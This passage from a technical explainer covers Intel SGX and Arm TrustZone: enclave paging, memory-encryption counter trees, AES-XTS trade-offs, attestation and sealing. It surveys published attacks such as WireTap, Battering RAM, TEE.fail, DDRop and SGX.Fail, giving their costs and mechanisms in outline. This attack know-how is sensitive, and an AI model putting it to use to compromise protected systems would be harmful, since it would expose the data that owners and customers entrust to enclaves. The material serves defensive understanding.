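For the check in step 4, EWB gives the page a new version number and computes an authentication code, a keyed checksum the kernel cannot forge. The code covers the page's contents, virtual address, permissions, owner and version number. The version number stays in the EPC, in a page called a version array.

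This defeats two subtler forms of the remapping attack that Costan and Devadas describe. In one, the kernel moves the error and disclosure procedures out to disk, swaps their contents and loads them back, without changing the page table. The authentication code reveals the swap because it ties each page's contents to its virtual address. In the other, the kernel swaps the physical locations of the two pages and updates the page table correctly, but leaves the old translations in the TLB of the core that is running the enclave. EWB prevents this because it does not move a page until every such core has left the enclave.

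The version number prevents the kernel from restoring an older copy. If an enclave lowers a customer's remaining credit from $500 to $20, the kernel might try to reload the older page, which still lists $500. That copy's authentication code is genuine, but its version number no longer matches the one in the EPC.

A version array holds 512 version numbers. The kernel can move version arrays out of the EPC too, as long as another version array holds their version numbers, so at least one must stay in the EPC. An enclave can therefore be much larger than the EPC, but moving pages in and out slows it down.

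### From 128 megabytes to 512 gigabytes

Most early SGX processors had an EPC of about 128 megabytes, of which applications could use only about 94, according to *TEEMon* (2020). All enclaves on a machine had to share that space. A model with one billion 2-byte weights takes up 2 gigabytes, more than 20 times the usable space.

A larger enclave would still run, but each missing page forced the program to exit the enclave and required kernel work, encryption and decryption. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* warns that this can easily become the bottleneck once a program regularly uses more than 128 megabytes. *A Comprehensive Benchmark Suite for Intel SGX* (2022) also found that programs behaved markedly differently when they outgrew the EPC.

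The server processors of 2021 raised the limit to 512 gigabytes, about 4,000 times as much. According to *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025), Intel achieved this by switching to a faster form of memory encryption and giving up some protection against physical tampering. These processors also include a revision called SGX2, which lets an enclave add memory after loading. With the original version, the developer had to decide in advance how much memory the enclave would need.

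### Running an existing program with Gramine

An ordinary program makes system calls throughout its code, so it will not run in an enclave without changes. At first, developers had to divide their programs by hand, deciding which functions to put inside the enclave and writing code for every call across its boundary. That is practical for a small function that signs messages, but much less so for a database or an AI program that depends on dozens of libraries.

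A library operating system avoids most of this work. It runs in the enclave with a single program and provides that program with operating system services. Gramine, one of the best known, runs unmodified Linux applications this way. It was formerly called Graphene, and *Graphene-SGX* (2017) disputed the belief that such a library would ruin performance and add far too much trusted code.

Kowalczyk, Kuvaiskii and colleagues show the program, its libraries, the standard C library and Gramine inside the enclave. When the program makes a system call, the C library passes it to Gramine as an ordinary function call, without leaving the enclave. Gramine handles what it can and sends the rest to the Linux kernel outside through a deliberately narrow interface, which is guarded by a shielding layer.

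The developer's main task is to write a manifest, a file that lists the program, the files it needs and its settings. The manifest includes hashes of those files, so Gramine can detect when the kernel supplies a changed library. File and network operations still leave the enclave, and the developer must also trust everything Gramine brings into it.

### Worlds and enclaves compared

| | TrustZone | SGX |
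|---|---|---|
| What the hardware divides | The whole chip, including memory and devices | The memory of one program |
| Who creates the protected space | The device maker's code, at boot | The ordinary kernel, when a program asks for an enclave |
| How many can exist | One secure world, which many trusted applications can share | Many enclaves, as far as memory allows |
| What keeps protected programs apart | The trusted OS | The processor |
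| Who manages the protected page tables | The trusted OS | The ordinary kernel |
| Whether it can own a sensor or screen | Yes | No |

SGX separates the bank and the film studio better than TrustZone, where they share a phone's secure world. Each would have its own enclave, and the EPCM would record different owners for their pages, so a bug in the studio's code would not expose the bank's keys. SGX would also be easier for the developer of the face-recognition model, because an enclave does not need a place in the device maker's trusted OS.

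TrustZone's secure world has its own page tables, so the normal kernel cannot cause page faults in a trusted application and learn from them, as it can with an SGX enclave.

TrustZone can also reserve a device, such as a keypad, for secure software, but SGX cannot reserve one for an enclave. If someone presses a key while an enclave is running, the interrupt forces the processor to exit the enclave, and the kernel handles the key press. The processor also blocks DMA transfers to the EPC, so an image from a camera arrives in ordinary memory first.

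Suppose a bank put its face-matching software in an enclave on a laptop. The enclave would protect the customer's template, but malware in the kernel could copy each new image or substitute an old recording. The malware could also change the payee shown on the screen. A camera that encrypted its images so that only the enclave could decrypt them would solve part of the problem, but SGX does not provide one. The bank's fraud model on a server does not need such a camera, because its inputs come over the network and the bank can encrypt them before they reach the machine.

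## Memory encryption: secrecy, integrity and freshness

The access checks in TrustZone and SGX stop other software on the same processor, but not someone who directly reads the memory chips or the wires that lead to them. The usual defense is to encrypt the memory, but "encrypted memory" can mean up to three protections. In the earlier example, an enclave lowers a customer's credit from $500 to $20. Secrecy hides both numbers from a person with access to the chips, integrity stops that person from changing the $20 undetected, and freshness stops them from putting back the genuine $500 record from an hour earlier.

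Whether memory needs integrity and freshness as well as secrecy depends on what the attacker can do. Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, gives the example of a cold boot attack, in which someone takes a locked machine and copies its memory once. Encryption alone is enough to defeat this attack. Protecting against an attacker who can also write to memory while the machine runs requires integrity checks, and Gueron considers freshness critical for SGX as well. Without freshness, an attacker could load a forged enclave, record its memory, load the genuine enclave and then overwrite part of it with the recording. The processor would then report the genuine enclave's measurement while running the forged code.

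### The engine in the first SGX chips

The first SGX chips used a circuit called the memory encryption engine to provide secrecy, integrity and freshness. The engine protects the memory reserved for SGX in 64-byte units called cache lines. It generates random keys each time the machine boots, and the keys never leave the chip.

For secrecy, the engine uses AES, the standard cipher, in counter mode. Every cache line has a version, a 56-bit number that changes each time the processor writes the line. The engine splits the line into four 16-byte blocks and encrypts each one as follows:

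ciphertext = plaintext ⊕ AES(key; address, block number, version)

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which flips a bit of the plaintext wherever the AES output has a 1. If the enclave writes 500 twice to the same address, the version differs, which changes the AES output and therefore the ciphertext. The scheme would fail if a version repeated, because anyone could combine the two ciphertexts to cancel out the AES output. Gueron calculates that using up all the versions would take about eight years of continuous writing, and the design requires a restart with new keys before that can happen.

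Counter mode does not protect integrity. An attacker without the key can flip any bit of the decrypted data by flipping the same bit of the ciphertext. The engine therefore computes a 56-bit authentication tag, a keyed checksum of the ciphertext, its address and its version. When the processor reads the line back, the engine recomputes the tag and compares it with the stored one. If they differ, the engine discards the data and locks the memory controller, and the machine hangs until someone reboots it.

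The short tag is safe because a wrong guess forces a reboot. An attacker therefore gets one guess per boot, with a 1 in 2⁵⁶ chance of success. Even assuming a boot time of one millisecond, far shorter than on any real machine, Gueron calculates that the first success would take an expected two million years.

The engine does not hide which addresses the processor uses. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues recovered an enclave's memory access patterns from the unencrypted address signals.

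### A replayed block in a toy tree

There are too many versions and tags to keep on the chip, so they are stored in ordinary memory too. An attacker who restores an old ciphertext can also restore its old tag and version, and all three will match. To detect this, the engine uses a counter tree, in which a second layer of counters protects the versions, a third protects the second, and so on, until the last layer is small enough to keep on the chip.

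Gueron explains it with a tree of four data blocks and a single counter at the root. The example here uses the same tree with small invented numbers. Each tag is the last three digits of 3 × contents + 7 × counter. We assume that the attacker can't work out this rule, since a real tag depends on secret keys. The data are left unencrypted so that the arithmetic is easy to follow.

The four blocks have versions 3, 7, 5 and 2, and the second block holds the customer's credit. The engine uses that block's version, 7, to make a tag for the credit. It then uses the root counter to make a second tag for the four versions, read together as the number 3752. Then the enclave lowers the credit to $20.

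| Item | Location | Before the write | After the write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Memory | 500 | 20 |
| Tag on the credit | Memory | 549 | 116 |
| Versions | Memory | 3, 7, 5, 2 | 3, 8, 5, 2 |
| Tag on the versions | Memory | 375 | 682 |
| Root counter | Chip | 17 | 18 |

An attacker who wants the $500 back can try four things:

1. Change only the credit to 500. The engine computes 3 × 500 + 7 × 8 = 1556, so it expects the tag 556, but memory holds 116.
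2. Restore the old tag, 549, as well. The engine still expects 556.
3. Restore the old version, 7, too. The credit now passes, because 3 × 500 + 7 × 7 = 1549. But the engine also checks the versions against the root: 3 × 3752 + 7 × 18 = 11382, which gives 382, and memory holds 682.
4. Restore everything, including the old tag on the versions. Memory now holds 375, and the engine expects 382.

In the fourth attempt, the attacker restores an exact copy of what memory held an hour ago. This fails only because the root counter has since increased from 17 to 18, and the attacker cannot reach inside the chip to change it back.

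The engine also verifies the versions already in memory before each write. Suppose the attacker restores the old credit with its tag and version just before the enclave writes to the third block. An engine that skipped this check would raise the third version from 5 to 6 and compute a new, genuine tag over the versions 3, 7, 6 and 2. The old $500 would then pass every later check. The real engine would find the same mismatch as in the third attempt.

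### What the tree costs

In the real tree, one 64-byte line holds eight 56-bit counters and the tag that protects them, so each layer is an eighth the size of the one below. With a 128-megabyte region, 4 kilobytes of on-chip storage can secure 96 megabytes of data. The other 32 megabytes hold versions, tags, the upper layers and some padding.

The tree also slows memory access. In the worst case, reading one line of data means fetching six lines: the data, its tag, its version and three layers of counters. The engine keeps verified versions and counters in a small cache, and it can stop climbing the tree once it finds the value it needs there. In the best case, it fetches two lines.

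Gueron measured how much the memory encryption engine slowed a program that plays the board game Go, using ten input files. The slowdown ranged from 2.2% to 14% and averaged 5.5%. Gueron chose this test to isolate the engine's effect, because the whole enclave fit in protected memory and rarely exited. The slowdown varied with how often the program needed data that was not in the processor's caches, so the most memory-intensive programs would presumably slow down more than the Go program did.

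### Why server SGX dropped the tree

This overhead was tolerable at 128 megabytes. *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains why Intel gave up the tree for large servers. Intel could have extended it by adding either on-chip storage or more layers. Adding storage increases the protected memory only in proportion, and chip area is expensive. Each added layer multiplies the protected memory by eight, but adds a memory access to every full check. At that rate, 512 gigabytes would need five more layers, so an uncached read would fetch 11 lines instead of six, and the tree and its tags would take up about 128 gigabytes.

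Intel switched to AES-XTS, an encryption mode that stores nothing besides the ciphertext. An Intel support page attributes the 512-gigabyte limit to this change. The limit is per processor, so a two-processor machine can have a terabyte. Encryption adds a slight delay to each memory access but requires no extra fetches.

According to Johnson and colleagues, this gives up integrity and replay protection against an attacker with hardware access. They still list secrecy, but only if the attacker sees a ciphertext once, and not while the data are changing.

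Dropping the tree also removed a protection against software attacks, which Intel had to replace. A malicious administrator might configure a server's memory so that two addresses lead to the same physical location, one inside the enclave page cache and the other outside it, where SGX's access checks do not apply. The old engine would have detected any change made through the second address. Server SGX instead uses a spare bit stored with each line of memory to record whether the last write came from SGX. An ordinary read of an SGX line returns a fixed value, so software cannot obtain even the ciphertext. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software has overwritten, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX. This check cannot detect two addresses for the same location while the machine runs if both are inside the protected region, so firmware looks for such pairs at boot.

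Software attackers are therefore no better off than before. *Obelix* (2025) contrasts SGX, which prohibits the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext, with AMD's server protection, SEV, which also uses deterministic encryption but allowed such reads.

### The same attack without the tree

In the toy example, memory now holds only the encrypted credit. Suppose AES-XTS encrypts 500 at this address as 731, and 20 as 284. The attacker copies 731 before the enclave lowers the credit to 20, then writes it back. The processor decrypts 731 and gets 500. It has no version, tag or root counter to check this value against, so the customer has $500 of credit again.

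An attacker who overwrites ciphertext with an arbitrary number, say 615, has less control. With AES-XTS, changing even one bit of ciphertext scrambles the whole 16-byte block when it is decrypted, so 615 will decrypt to an unpredictable value. The processor will still accept that value. The attacker is unlikely to get a chosen credit limit this way, but may be able to turn on a yes-or-no setting.

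Secrecy suffers as well. If the customer repays the debt and the credit returns to 500, memory holds 731 again, and anyone who is recording the traffic learns that the old balance is back. The reason is in the form of the encryption:

ciphertext = AES-XTS(key; address, plaintext)

The key stays the same until the machine reboots, so until then the same plaintext at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. In the old engine, the repayment would have been the third write, with version 9 and a new ciphertext.

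An attacker who can record the ciphertexts at an address while known values are written there can build a dictionary of which ciphertext stands for which value. A technical paper from Intel (2026) describes this attack and rates secrecy against physical attackers as only "partial". Each 16-byte block has its own dictionary. Developers can defend a block by mixing random values into it, but these must change with every write, because adding randomness once only makes the dictionary longer. This takes extra memory and recreates part of what the old engine did.

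Dictionaries work best on data with few possible values, such as the result of a face match. They work poorly on the weights of a fraud model, because sixteen bytes hold eight 2-byte weights, which have far too many combinations to list. A dictionary can still expose the weights indirectly if it lets the attacker work out a key that protects them.

Newer Intel servers offer an optional intermediate level of protection. The processor stores a tag with each line, about half as long as the old engine's, in the memory reserved for error correction. This needs no extra fetches but leaves less room to correct ordinary memory errors. The tag covers the ciphertext and the address but not a version. The check would therefore reject the arbitrary 615 but accept the replayed 731, because 731 is a genuine old value and the attacker can restore its original tag along with it.

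### Where TrustZone stands

TrustZone filters access to memory but does not require encryption. Ali, Omar and colleagues compared six security designs in *Hardware Root-of-Trust implementations in Trusted Execution Environments* and found that only TrustZone lacked an encryption engine. Physical attacks are outside TrustZone's scope.

Chip makers can add memory protections that TrustZone lacks. Ali and colleagues cite NXP's Trust Architecture for embedded devices, which combines an Arm core and TrustZone with a tamper-detection monitor and an engine that encrypts data bound for memory. They also cite Apple's T2 security chip for computers, which has its own AES engine. But the T2 is a separate processor, not a TrustZone secure world.

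| Promise against a physical attacker | First SGX chips | Server SGX | Server SGX with integrity tags | TrustZone, nothing added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Yes | Partial | Partial | No |
| Integrity | Yes | No | Partial | No |
| Freshness | Yes | No | No | No |

The weaknesses in the last column are less serious for a phone than they look. Filtering uses no memory, adds almost no time, and fully protects against malware in the normal kernel. It does not protect against a cold boot attack. If the phone's maker has added no encryption, a thief who copies the memory chips while the secure world has the customer's face template in memory gets the template in plain form. But this attack is harder on a phone than on a server, because a phone's memory is soldered in place, while a server has memory slots that technicians open routinely.

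### Four attacks through the memory slot

Since the autumn of 2025, researchers in four studies have tested weaknesses in server memory encryption by fitting an interposer between the processor and a memory module.

| Study | Memory | Cost of equipment | What the interposer does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Records traffic | Extracts SGX's signing keys |
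| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirects memory accesses | Reads and changes enclave memory |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic | Extracts signing keys from fully updated machines |
| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Discards chosen writes | Reads a protected virtual machine's memory |

WireTap and TEE.fail are attacks on secrecy. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built dictionaries like those described above and used them to recover the keys that Intel's own enclaves use to sign statements about a machine. An attacker with such a key can vouch for an enclave that doesn't exist. *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025) reported the WireTap result, on older servers. TEE.fail extended it to DDR5 and to every recent generation of Xeon, including the Xeon 6.

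Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) carried out TEE.fail for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, and argue that a hobbyist could do the same. They note that earlier work put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, to direct the enclave's data to the right memory module.

Battering RAM and DDRop attack integrity and freshness by interfering with memory traffic. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, makes two addresses lead to the same memory location after the boot-time checks have finished. Johnson and colleagues had tried to prevent software from doing this. KU Leuven says the attack requires only limited physical access to the motherboard.

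DDR5 works differently, which blocks that approach. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) got around this by stopping selected writes from reaching memory. In the toy example, the enclave writes 20, but memory still holds the encrypted 500. The researchers compare such memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. The key still opens the old entry, and nothing shows that a later one is missing.

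Their attack works on server SGX and on AMD's SEV-SNP, but they achieved the most with it on TDX, Intel's protection for whole virtual machines. They switched a victim's virtual machine into debugging mode, which let them copy out its memory. To do this, they corrupted a setting whose new value they could not choose, and each attempt had a 50% chance of success. Intel's optional integrity tags would have prevented this step, but they did not prevent another result, in which the researchers gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one.

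The 2016 engine's design should have stopped all four attacks. Its ciphertexts never repeat, so an attacker can't build a dictionary of them, and its root counter advances even if a write to memory is lost. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies deterministic encryption as a major root cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail, and reports that the discontinued consumer version of SGX resists this class of attack. No update can restore that protection on existing servers, because the encryption is built into the circuitry. The Battering RAM team told SecurityWeek that neither software nor firmware can fix the flaw, and Intel told the TEE.fail team much the same about its processors.

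### "Out of scope" and the dishonest administrator

In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) said that such attacks are outside the protection AES-XTS offers, as it had stated in 2021. Intel did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It recommended the optional integrity tags against attacks like Battering RAM, and advised customers to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected. AMD took the same position on TEE.fail and planned no mitigation.

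Intel is right on the record, since the 2021 paper published a table of the missing protections. But the same paper opens by saying that cloud providers would like to be able to tell customers, "you don't have to trust us to not reveal your data". A security technology that excludes physical attacks from its threat model can only partly support that statement, because the provider has physical access to the servers.

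How much protection remains depends on which administrator the bank has in mind. A remote administrator who fully controls the kernel and hypervisor but cannot enter the machine room cannot mount any of the four attacks. Server SGX hides even the ciphertext from this person, and the protection holds as Intel describes it. An administrator who can open the server, or who has a friend among the technicians, is in a much stronger position, because DDRop needs only one short visit. The board takes minutes to install, runs at the memory's full speed and is then controlled by software, so the rest of the attack can be carried out remotely. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that someone could tamper with the hardware before delivery, or the authorities could compel the provider to give access.

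Excluding such attacks was easier to justify when they seemed to need a laboratory, since data center guards would probably notice a bulky instrument wired to a server for days. With $159 and a few minutes, anyone whose job includes replacing memory modules can now use an interposer. Manufacturers can still legitimately exclude these attacks, but server SGX then doesn't defend against much of what a dishonest administrator could do.

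It fails altogether when the operator is a stranger. Chuang and colleagues studied blockchain services that let anyone join with a machine that passes a remote check, wherever it is. Their operators have unlimited physical access to the machines and a financial motive to attack them, and the services had relied on the hardware so that nobody would need to trust the operators.

The available remedies all require trusting the operator again. Some services now check that a machine is in a recognized cloud, or accept only specific processors they know to be in a secure place. *TEE Anchor* argues that waiting for a hardware fix is unrealistic and proposes that organizations vouch for the machines they run. Intel points to certificates that let owners show which machines they control. A bank that adopts one of these remedies can protect its fraud model well against malware, other customers and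 remote staff, but it has to rely on the provider's locks, cameras and hiring to protect the model from people who can open the server.

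## Attestation and sealing: checking the code before releasing a secret

An enclave protects whatever code runs inside it, even if that code is malicious. The bank in the earlier example rents its server and can learn about it only over the network, from software that the provider controls. A dishonest administrator could run the fraud program outside an enclave and claim that it is inside one. The administrator could also use a genuine enclave to run a program that copies every secret it receives to a file. A customer sending an image of her face to a server takes the same two risks.

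Remote attestation lets a remote party check which code is in an enclave before sending it a secret. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) sets out Intel's design. SGX software ships without sensitive data. Once running, it proves its identity to the service provider and receives its secrets. It then seals them, encrypting them so that only the same enclave, or a related one, can decrypt them later.

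### The measurement and the signer

SGX gives each enclave two identities. The first, MRENCLAVE, is the enclave's measurement, a SHA-256 hash of a log that the processor keeps while the kernel builds the enclave. The log covers the pages' contents, relative positions and security flags. If an administrator changes one instruction of the fraud program, or loads two pages in the wrong order, the hash changes.

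MRSIGNER is a hash of the public key of whoever signed the enclave, usually its developer. All enclaves signed with the same key have the same MRSIGNER.

A verifier can require a specific MRENCLAVE or MRSIGNER value. A bank that wrote its own enclave can compute the expected MRENCLAVE itself and reject everything else, but it has to update that value with every release. If it checks MRSIGNER instead, it accepts any enclave from that signer, so it also has to check the version number to reject old versions with known bugs.

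### From a local report to a signed quote

Attestation starts inside the machine, where the enclave executes an instruction called EREPORT. This produces a report containing the enclave's two identities, its settings, the security version of the processor and a small field that the enclave fills in. The processor adds an authentication code to the report, using a key that only the processor and the receiving enclave can obtain. The receiving enclave recomputes the code, and a match shows that the report came from an enclave on the same machine. The kernel carries the report between the enclaves but can't forge it.

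A bank in another city cannot obtain that key, so it cannot check the report. Intel therefore supplies a "quoting enclave" for each machine. This enclave checks the local report and replaces the authentication code with a digital signature, which anyone can verify with a public key. The signed result is called a quote.

### From Intel's online service to certificates

At first, the quoting enclave signed quotes with Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID). An EPID signature shows that some chip in a large group made it, but not which one. Intel chose this because a personal computer that signed everything with its own key would be easy to track. Verifiers typically checked a quote by sending it to Intel's online attestation service.

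This suited laptops better than data centers. Intel lists the objections: some networks cannot reach the internet, some organizations don't want to leave a trust decision to a third party, and some distributed applications work better without a single point of verification. Some customers also had requirements that conflicted with EPID's anonymity.

Intel's replacement uses ECDSA, an ordinary signature scheme, and a chain of certificates. Sharemind's *Intel SGX Remote Attestation* describes the chain. Intel's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for a key that belongs to one processor. The processor's key certifies the quoting enclave's signing key. A bank can download the certificates once and check quotes on its own computers. Intel shut down the EPID service on April 2, 2025, and ECDSA is now the only kind of remote attestation SGX supports.

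The bank no longer has to contact Intel for every quote, but it still has to trust Intel, because whoever holds the root key can certify a processor that does not exist.

### The bank releases the key to its fraud model

The bank encrypts the weights of its fraud model and uploads them to the rented server, where the provider can store them anywhere. It then has to get the decryption key into the enclave and nowhere else:

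1. The bank sends the server a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. The enclave generates a new pair of keys. It puts a hash of the nonce and its new public key into the free field of its report.
3. The quoting enclave turns the report into a quote. The host program sends the quote and the public key to the bank.
4. The bank checks the quote.
5. If every check passes, the bank encrypts the model key with the enclave's public key and sends it. The host program passes the message on but can't read it, because the private key has never left the enclave.
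6. The enclave decrypts the model key, and then the weights.

Step 4 consists of several checks, and each one blocks a different attack.

| What the bank checks | What an administrator could do without the check |
|---|---|
| The certificates lead to Intel's root key, and Intel has not revoked them | Send a quote from a software imitation of SGX |
| The processor has current security updates | Read the enclave through a known flaw |
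| MRENCLAVE matches the bank's own build | Run a genuine enclave with code that leaks the key |
| Debugging is off | Read the right enclave with a debugger |
| The hash includes the bank's nonce | Reuse an old quote whose private key has since leaked |
| The hash includes the public key that the bank received | Send a different public key along with a genuine quote |

If all these checks pass, the bank knows that a processor certified by Intel loaded exactly the bank's program, with debugging off, and that the public key came from that program.

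Attestation does not show that the program is free of bugs. A buggy enclave's measurement is as valid as a correct one's, and it does not change if an attacker later exploits the bug. Some processor flaws also require changes to the enclave's own code, and Intel notes that its attestation data cannot show whether an enclave has them. A bank that compiled the enclave itself can check for these changes, but a customer relying on someone else's enclave has to ask the developer.

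The quote also does not include where the machine is or who can physically open it. This is a serious gap now that researchers have used interposers to extract processors' certification keys and forge quotes that pass verification without any enclave.

Cloud customers can pay someone else to check the attestation. Google accepts this in its review of Intel's protection for virtual machines, but says that customers "must ultimately own that decision". An outside service can confirm that a signature is valid, but the customer has to decide which measurement to expect and how old a security update to tolerate.

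### Sealing the key for the next restart

When the server restarts, the enclave and its contents disappear. To avoid repeating the exchange each time, the enclave can seal the model key and give the ciphertext to the host program to store on disk. The fraud model can then start even when the bank's key server is down.

For this it needs a key that will still exist after the restart, and it gets one from an instruction called EGETKEY. The processor does not store sealing keys. It derives the key again at each request, roughly as follows:

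sealing key = KDF(chip's secret; enclave's identity, security version, owner's value)

KDF stands for key derivation function, which turns these inputs into a key that nobody can work out without the chip's secret. The processor fills in the identity of the enclave requesting the key, so different enclaves get different keys. The same enclave also gets a different key on another server.

According to *SGX Secure Enclaves In Practice* (Aumasson, 2016), Intel fuses two root keys into every processor, both specific to that chip. Intel keeps a copy of the attestation key but does not know the sealing key. If that is right, Intel could vouch for a fake enclave but could not decrypt what a real one has sealed.

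The enclave chooses which identity is used to derive the sealing key. With MRENCLAVE, only the exact same build can recover the data, so an updated version cannot read it. Anati and colleagues recommend MRENCLAVE for data such as login credentials, which a provider can cancel and reissue after a security flaw. With MRSIGNER, later versions from the same developer can read what earlier ones sealed.

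An enclave can request sealing keys for its own security version or earlier ones, but not later ones. Suppose the bank's first enclave has security version 1 and a bug that leaks memory, and the bank releases a fixed enclave with security version 2. The new enclave can read the old file and seal the model key again under version 2, and the old enclave cannot read the new file. But if the administrator kept a copy of the old file, the buggy enclave can still unseal it and leak the same model key. To be safe, the bank has to encrypt the weights with a new key, which works only if nobody has already used the old one.

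The owner's value, which Intel calls OwnerEpoch, protects sealed data when a machine changes hands. Changing it changes every sealing key on the machine, so the next owner cannot unseal the previous owner's data. If the machine was only away for repair, the owner can restore the old value and unseal the data again.

Sealing does not provide freshness, a guarantee that the sealed data is the latest version. Suppose the fraud enclave limits how many queries it answers each day, to prevent model stealing, and seals the running count to disk. An administrator can reset the count to zero by restarting the enclave with that morning's file. Anati and colleagues suggest combining sealing with a counter that can only go up, which the platform has to provide separately.

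### TrustZone and Android key attestation

TrustZone relies on secure boot, which stops a phone from running the wrong secure-world software but gives other parties no evidence of what is running. SGX instead loads any enclave and provides evidence of which one it is. Of the six designs that Ali and colleagues compared, only SGX had no secure boot.

TrustZone has no remote attestation of its own, so device makers have to build it in software. They install a signing key in the secure world and write a trusted application that signs with it. The main example is Android key attestation, which Google introduced in 2016 with Android 7.

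The customer's phone needs a secret key to log in to the bank. When she sets up the app, the bank sends a random challenge, and the app asks Android's Keystore to create the key. A trusted application generates it in the secure world and returns the public half with a chain of certificates that leads to a root key belonging to Google. The first certificate lists facts about the new key and the phone:

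- the bank's challenge, which shows that the certificate is new
- whether the key is in ordinary software, the TEE or a separate security chip
- how the phone may use the key, for example only after a fingerprint or face check
- whether the phone started with a verified operating system and a locked bootloader
- how recent the phone's security updates are

If the bank is satisfied, it registers the public key. Later logins need only a signature.

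Unlike an SGX quote, which identifies a program, Android's certificate describes a key. The bank learns that the key is in the secure world but gets no measurement of the trusted application that holds it, so it has to trust the phone's maker about what that application is.

The certificate also names the app that requested the key. Android supplies this name, not the secure world, so malware that controls the kernel could give the name of the bank's app instead. The evidence about the operating system describes only how the phone started, and malware may have taken over since.

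Like Intel, phone makers wanted to protect privacy, so they traditionally put the same attestation key in batches of at least 100,000 phones to keep it from identifying a single customer. But anyone who extracts the key from one phone can forge certificates for the whole batch, and Google can't revoke the key without cutting off all the uncompromised phones that use it. Newer phones avoid this problem by getting short-lived certificates from Google over the internet.

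### SGX.Fail: when an unpatched machine passes

When researchers find a flaw in SGX, Intel usually releases new microcode, the low-level code that controls how the processor carries out instructions. The update raises the processor's security version, and the machine gets new attestation keys to match. Machines without the update will eventually fail attestation. This process, which Intel calls TCB recovery, lets a bank, for example, trust a flawed processor again without replacing it.

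Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SGX.Fail*, studied how well this worked. On the EPID machines of the time, the update counted for attestation only if it came with the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer. Motherboard makers had to test and publish a BIOS for every product, and owners usually had to install it by hand. The researchers downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers and looked for fixes to six SGX flaws. A typical manufacturer took 52 days after a flaw became public to release fixes for half of its products. HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. These figures understate the delays because they leave out products that never got a fix.

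Developers had to choose between turning away customers with outdated machines and trusting those machines. PowerDVD, a program for playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, accepted outdated machines. The researchers used a known speculative-execution attack to extract the attestation keys from an old laptop processor, then ran PowerDVD's enclave outside SGX. The server that hands out disc keys could not distinguish it from one running inside SGX and sent the keys.

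In PowerDVD's case, attestation had correctly reported the machine as out of date. The Secret Network, a blockchain that used SGX to keep transactions private, did check for known flaws, but the check didn't protect it. Every enclave on the network held the same 32-byte master secret. On August 9, 2022, other researchers published a processor flaw that exposed enclave data, but Intel had scheduled the TCB recovery for March 7, 2023. Until then, a vulnerable machine would still pass the check. Van Schaik and colleagues bought a vulnerable server, joined the network by following its public instructions, and extracted the secret when the enclave unsealed it.

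The network stopped accepting new machines on October 4, within days of hearing from the researchers, and Intel moved the recovery forward to November 29 for some processors. Neither step could protect past transactions, because the network had never changed its master secret. Anyone who had joined with a vulnerable machine before October 4 had a sealed copy and could still extract it. The researchers' website, SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, cites the developers' estimate that 4% of registered machines were potentially vulnerable, and adds that this figure would not include a careful attacker.

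The bank can limit such damage by giving each server its own key and replacing the keys regularly. The researchers give developers similar advice and also recommend having a plan ready for the next recovery.

### How Intel's recovery works now

Intel has since removed part of the delay. For many SGX flaws, the operating system can now load the new microcode on a running server. It shuts down all enclaves, executes the EUPDATESVN instruction, and starts them again. Attestation then shows the new version. The operating system is still untrusted, but it can't fake the update because the processor itself reports the version. Some fixes still need a new BIOS.

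The other delay is deliberate, because services could lose a large share of their users at once if Intel marked every unpatched machine as out of date on the day of disclosure. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* describes two schedules. A verifier that requests "early" data gets the new requirements on the day Intel discloses the flaw. A verifier that requests "standard" data, or doesn't specify, gets them 12 months later. For the flaws that Intel disclosed on August 12, 2025, a bank that used the default could have kept accepting unpatched servers until August 12, 2026.

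The bank has little reason to accept a public flaw remaining open for a year. Unlike PowerDVD, which had to deal with thousands of home computers, the bank rents a few servers from a provider that it can press to install updates, so it can choose the early schedule.

Even an updated machine may not get a simple pass. The result can be "configuration needed", for example if the server has hyper-threading on, which lets two programs share a core, or "software hardening needed" if enclaves must contain their own fixes. A processor that Intel no longer services cannot get a positive result after the next recovery.

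### The key from a Gemini Lake chip

TCB recovery depends on the system's root secrets being safe. On March 31, 2026, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted the "Global Wrapping Key" from a Gemini Lake chip, a low-cost Intel processor for small computers. This key decrypts an individual device's SGX key.

Intel (2026) replied on April 8 that the work extended earlier research and relied on flaws it had already fixed, some dating from 2017. The researcher had physical access to the machines, which lacked current updates and a write protection that manufacturers should switch on before sale. Intel said the issue affects only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, and that it would update its attestation service to refer to the relevant security advisory.

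The reply explains how to prevent such an extraction, but updates cannot make a published key secret again. If every chip in the family has the same key, as its name suggests, even a well-maintained machine may be at risk from someone who can obtain its encrypted SGX key. Verifiers would then do best to reject the whole family. This would not affect the bank, since its fraud model runs on a Xeon server.

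### A genuine quote on the wrong connection

Once the fraud model is running, the bank needs a lasting connection to send it payments. The usual choice is TLS, the protocol that secures websites, which normally uses a certificate to show the client which server it has reached. "Attested TLS" adds a quote so that the client can also check the server's code. In 2026, researchers showed that many versions of attested TLS can give a client valid evidence and still leave it connected to an attacker.

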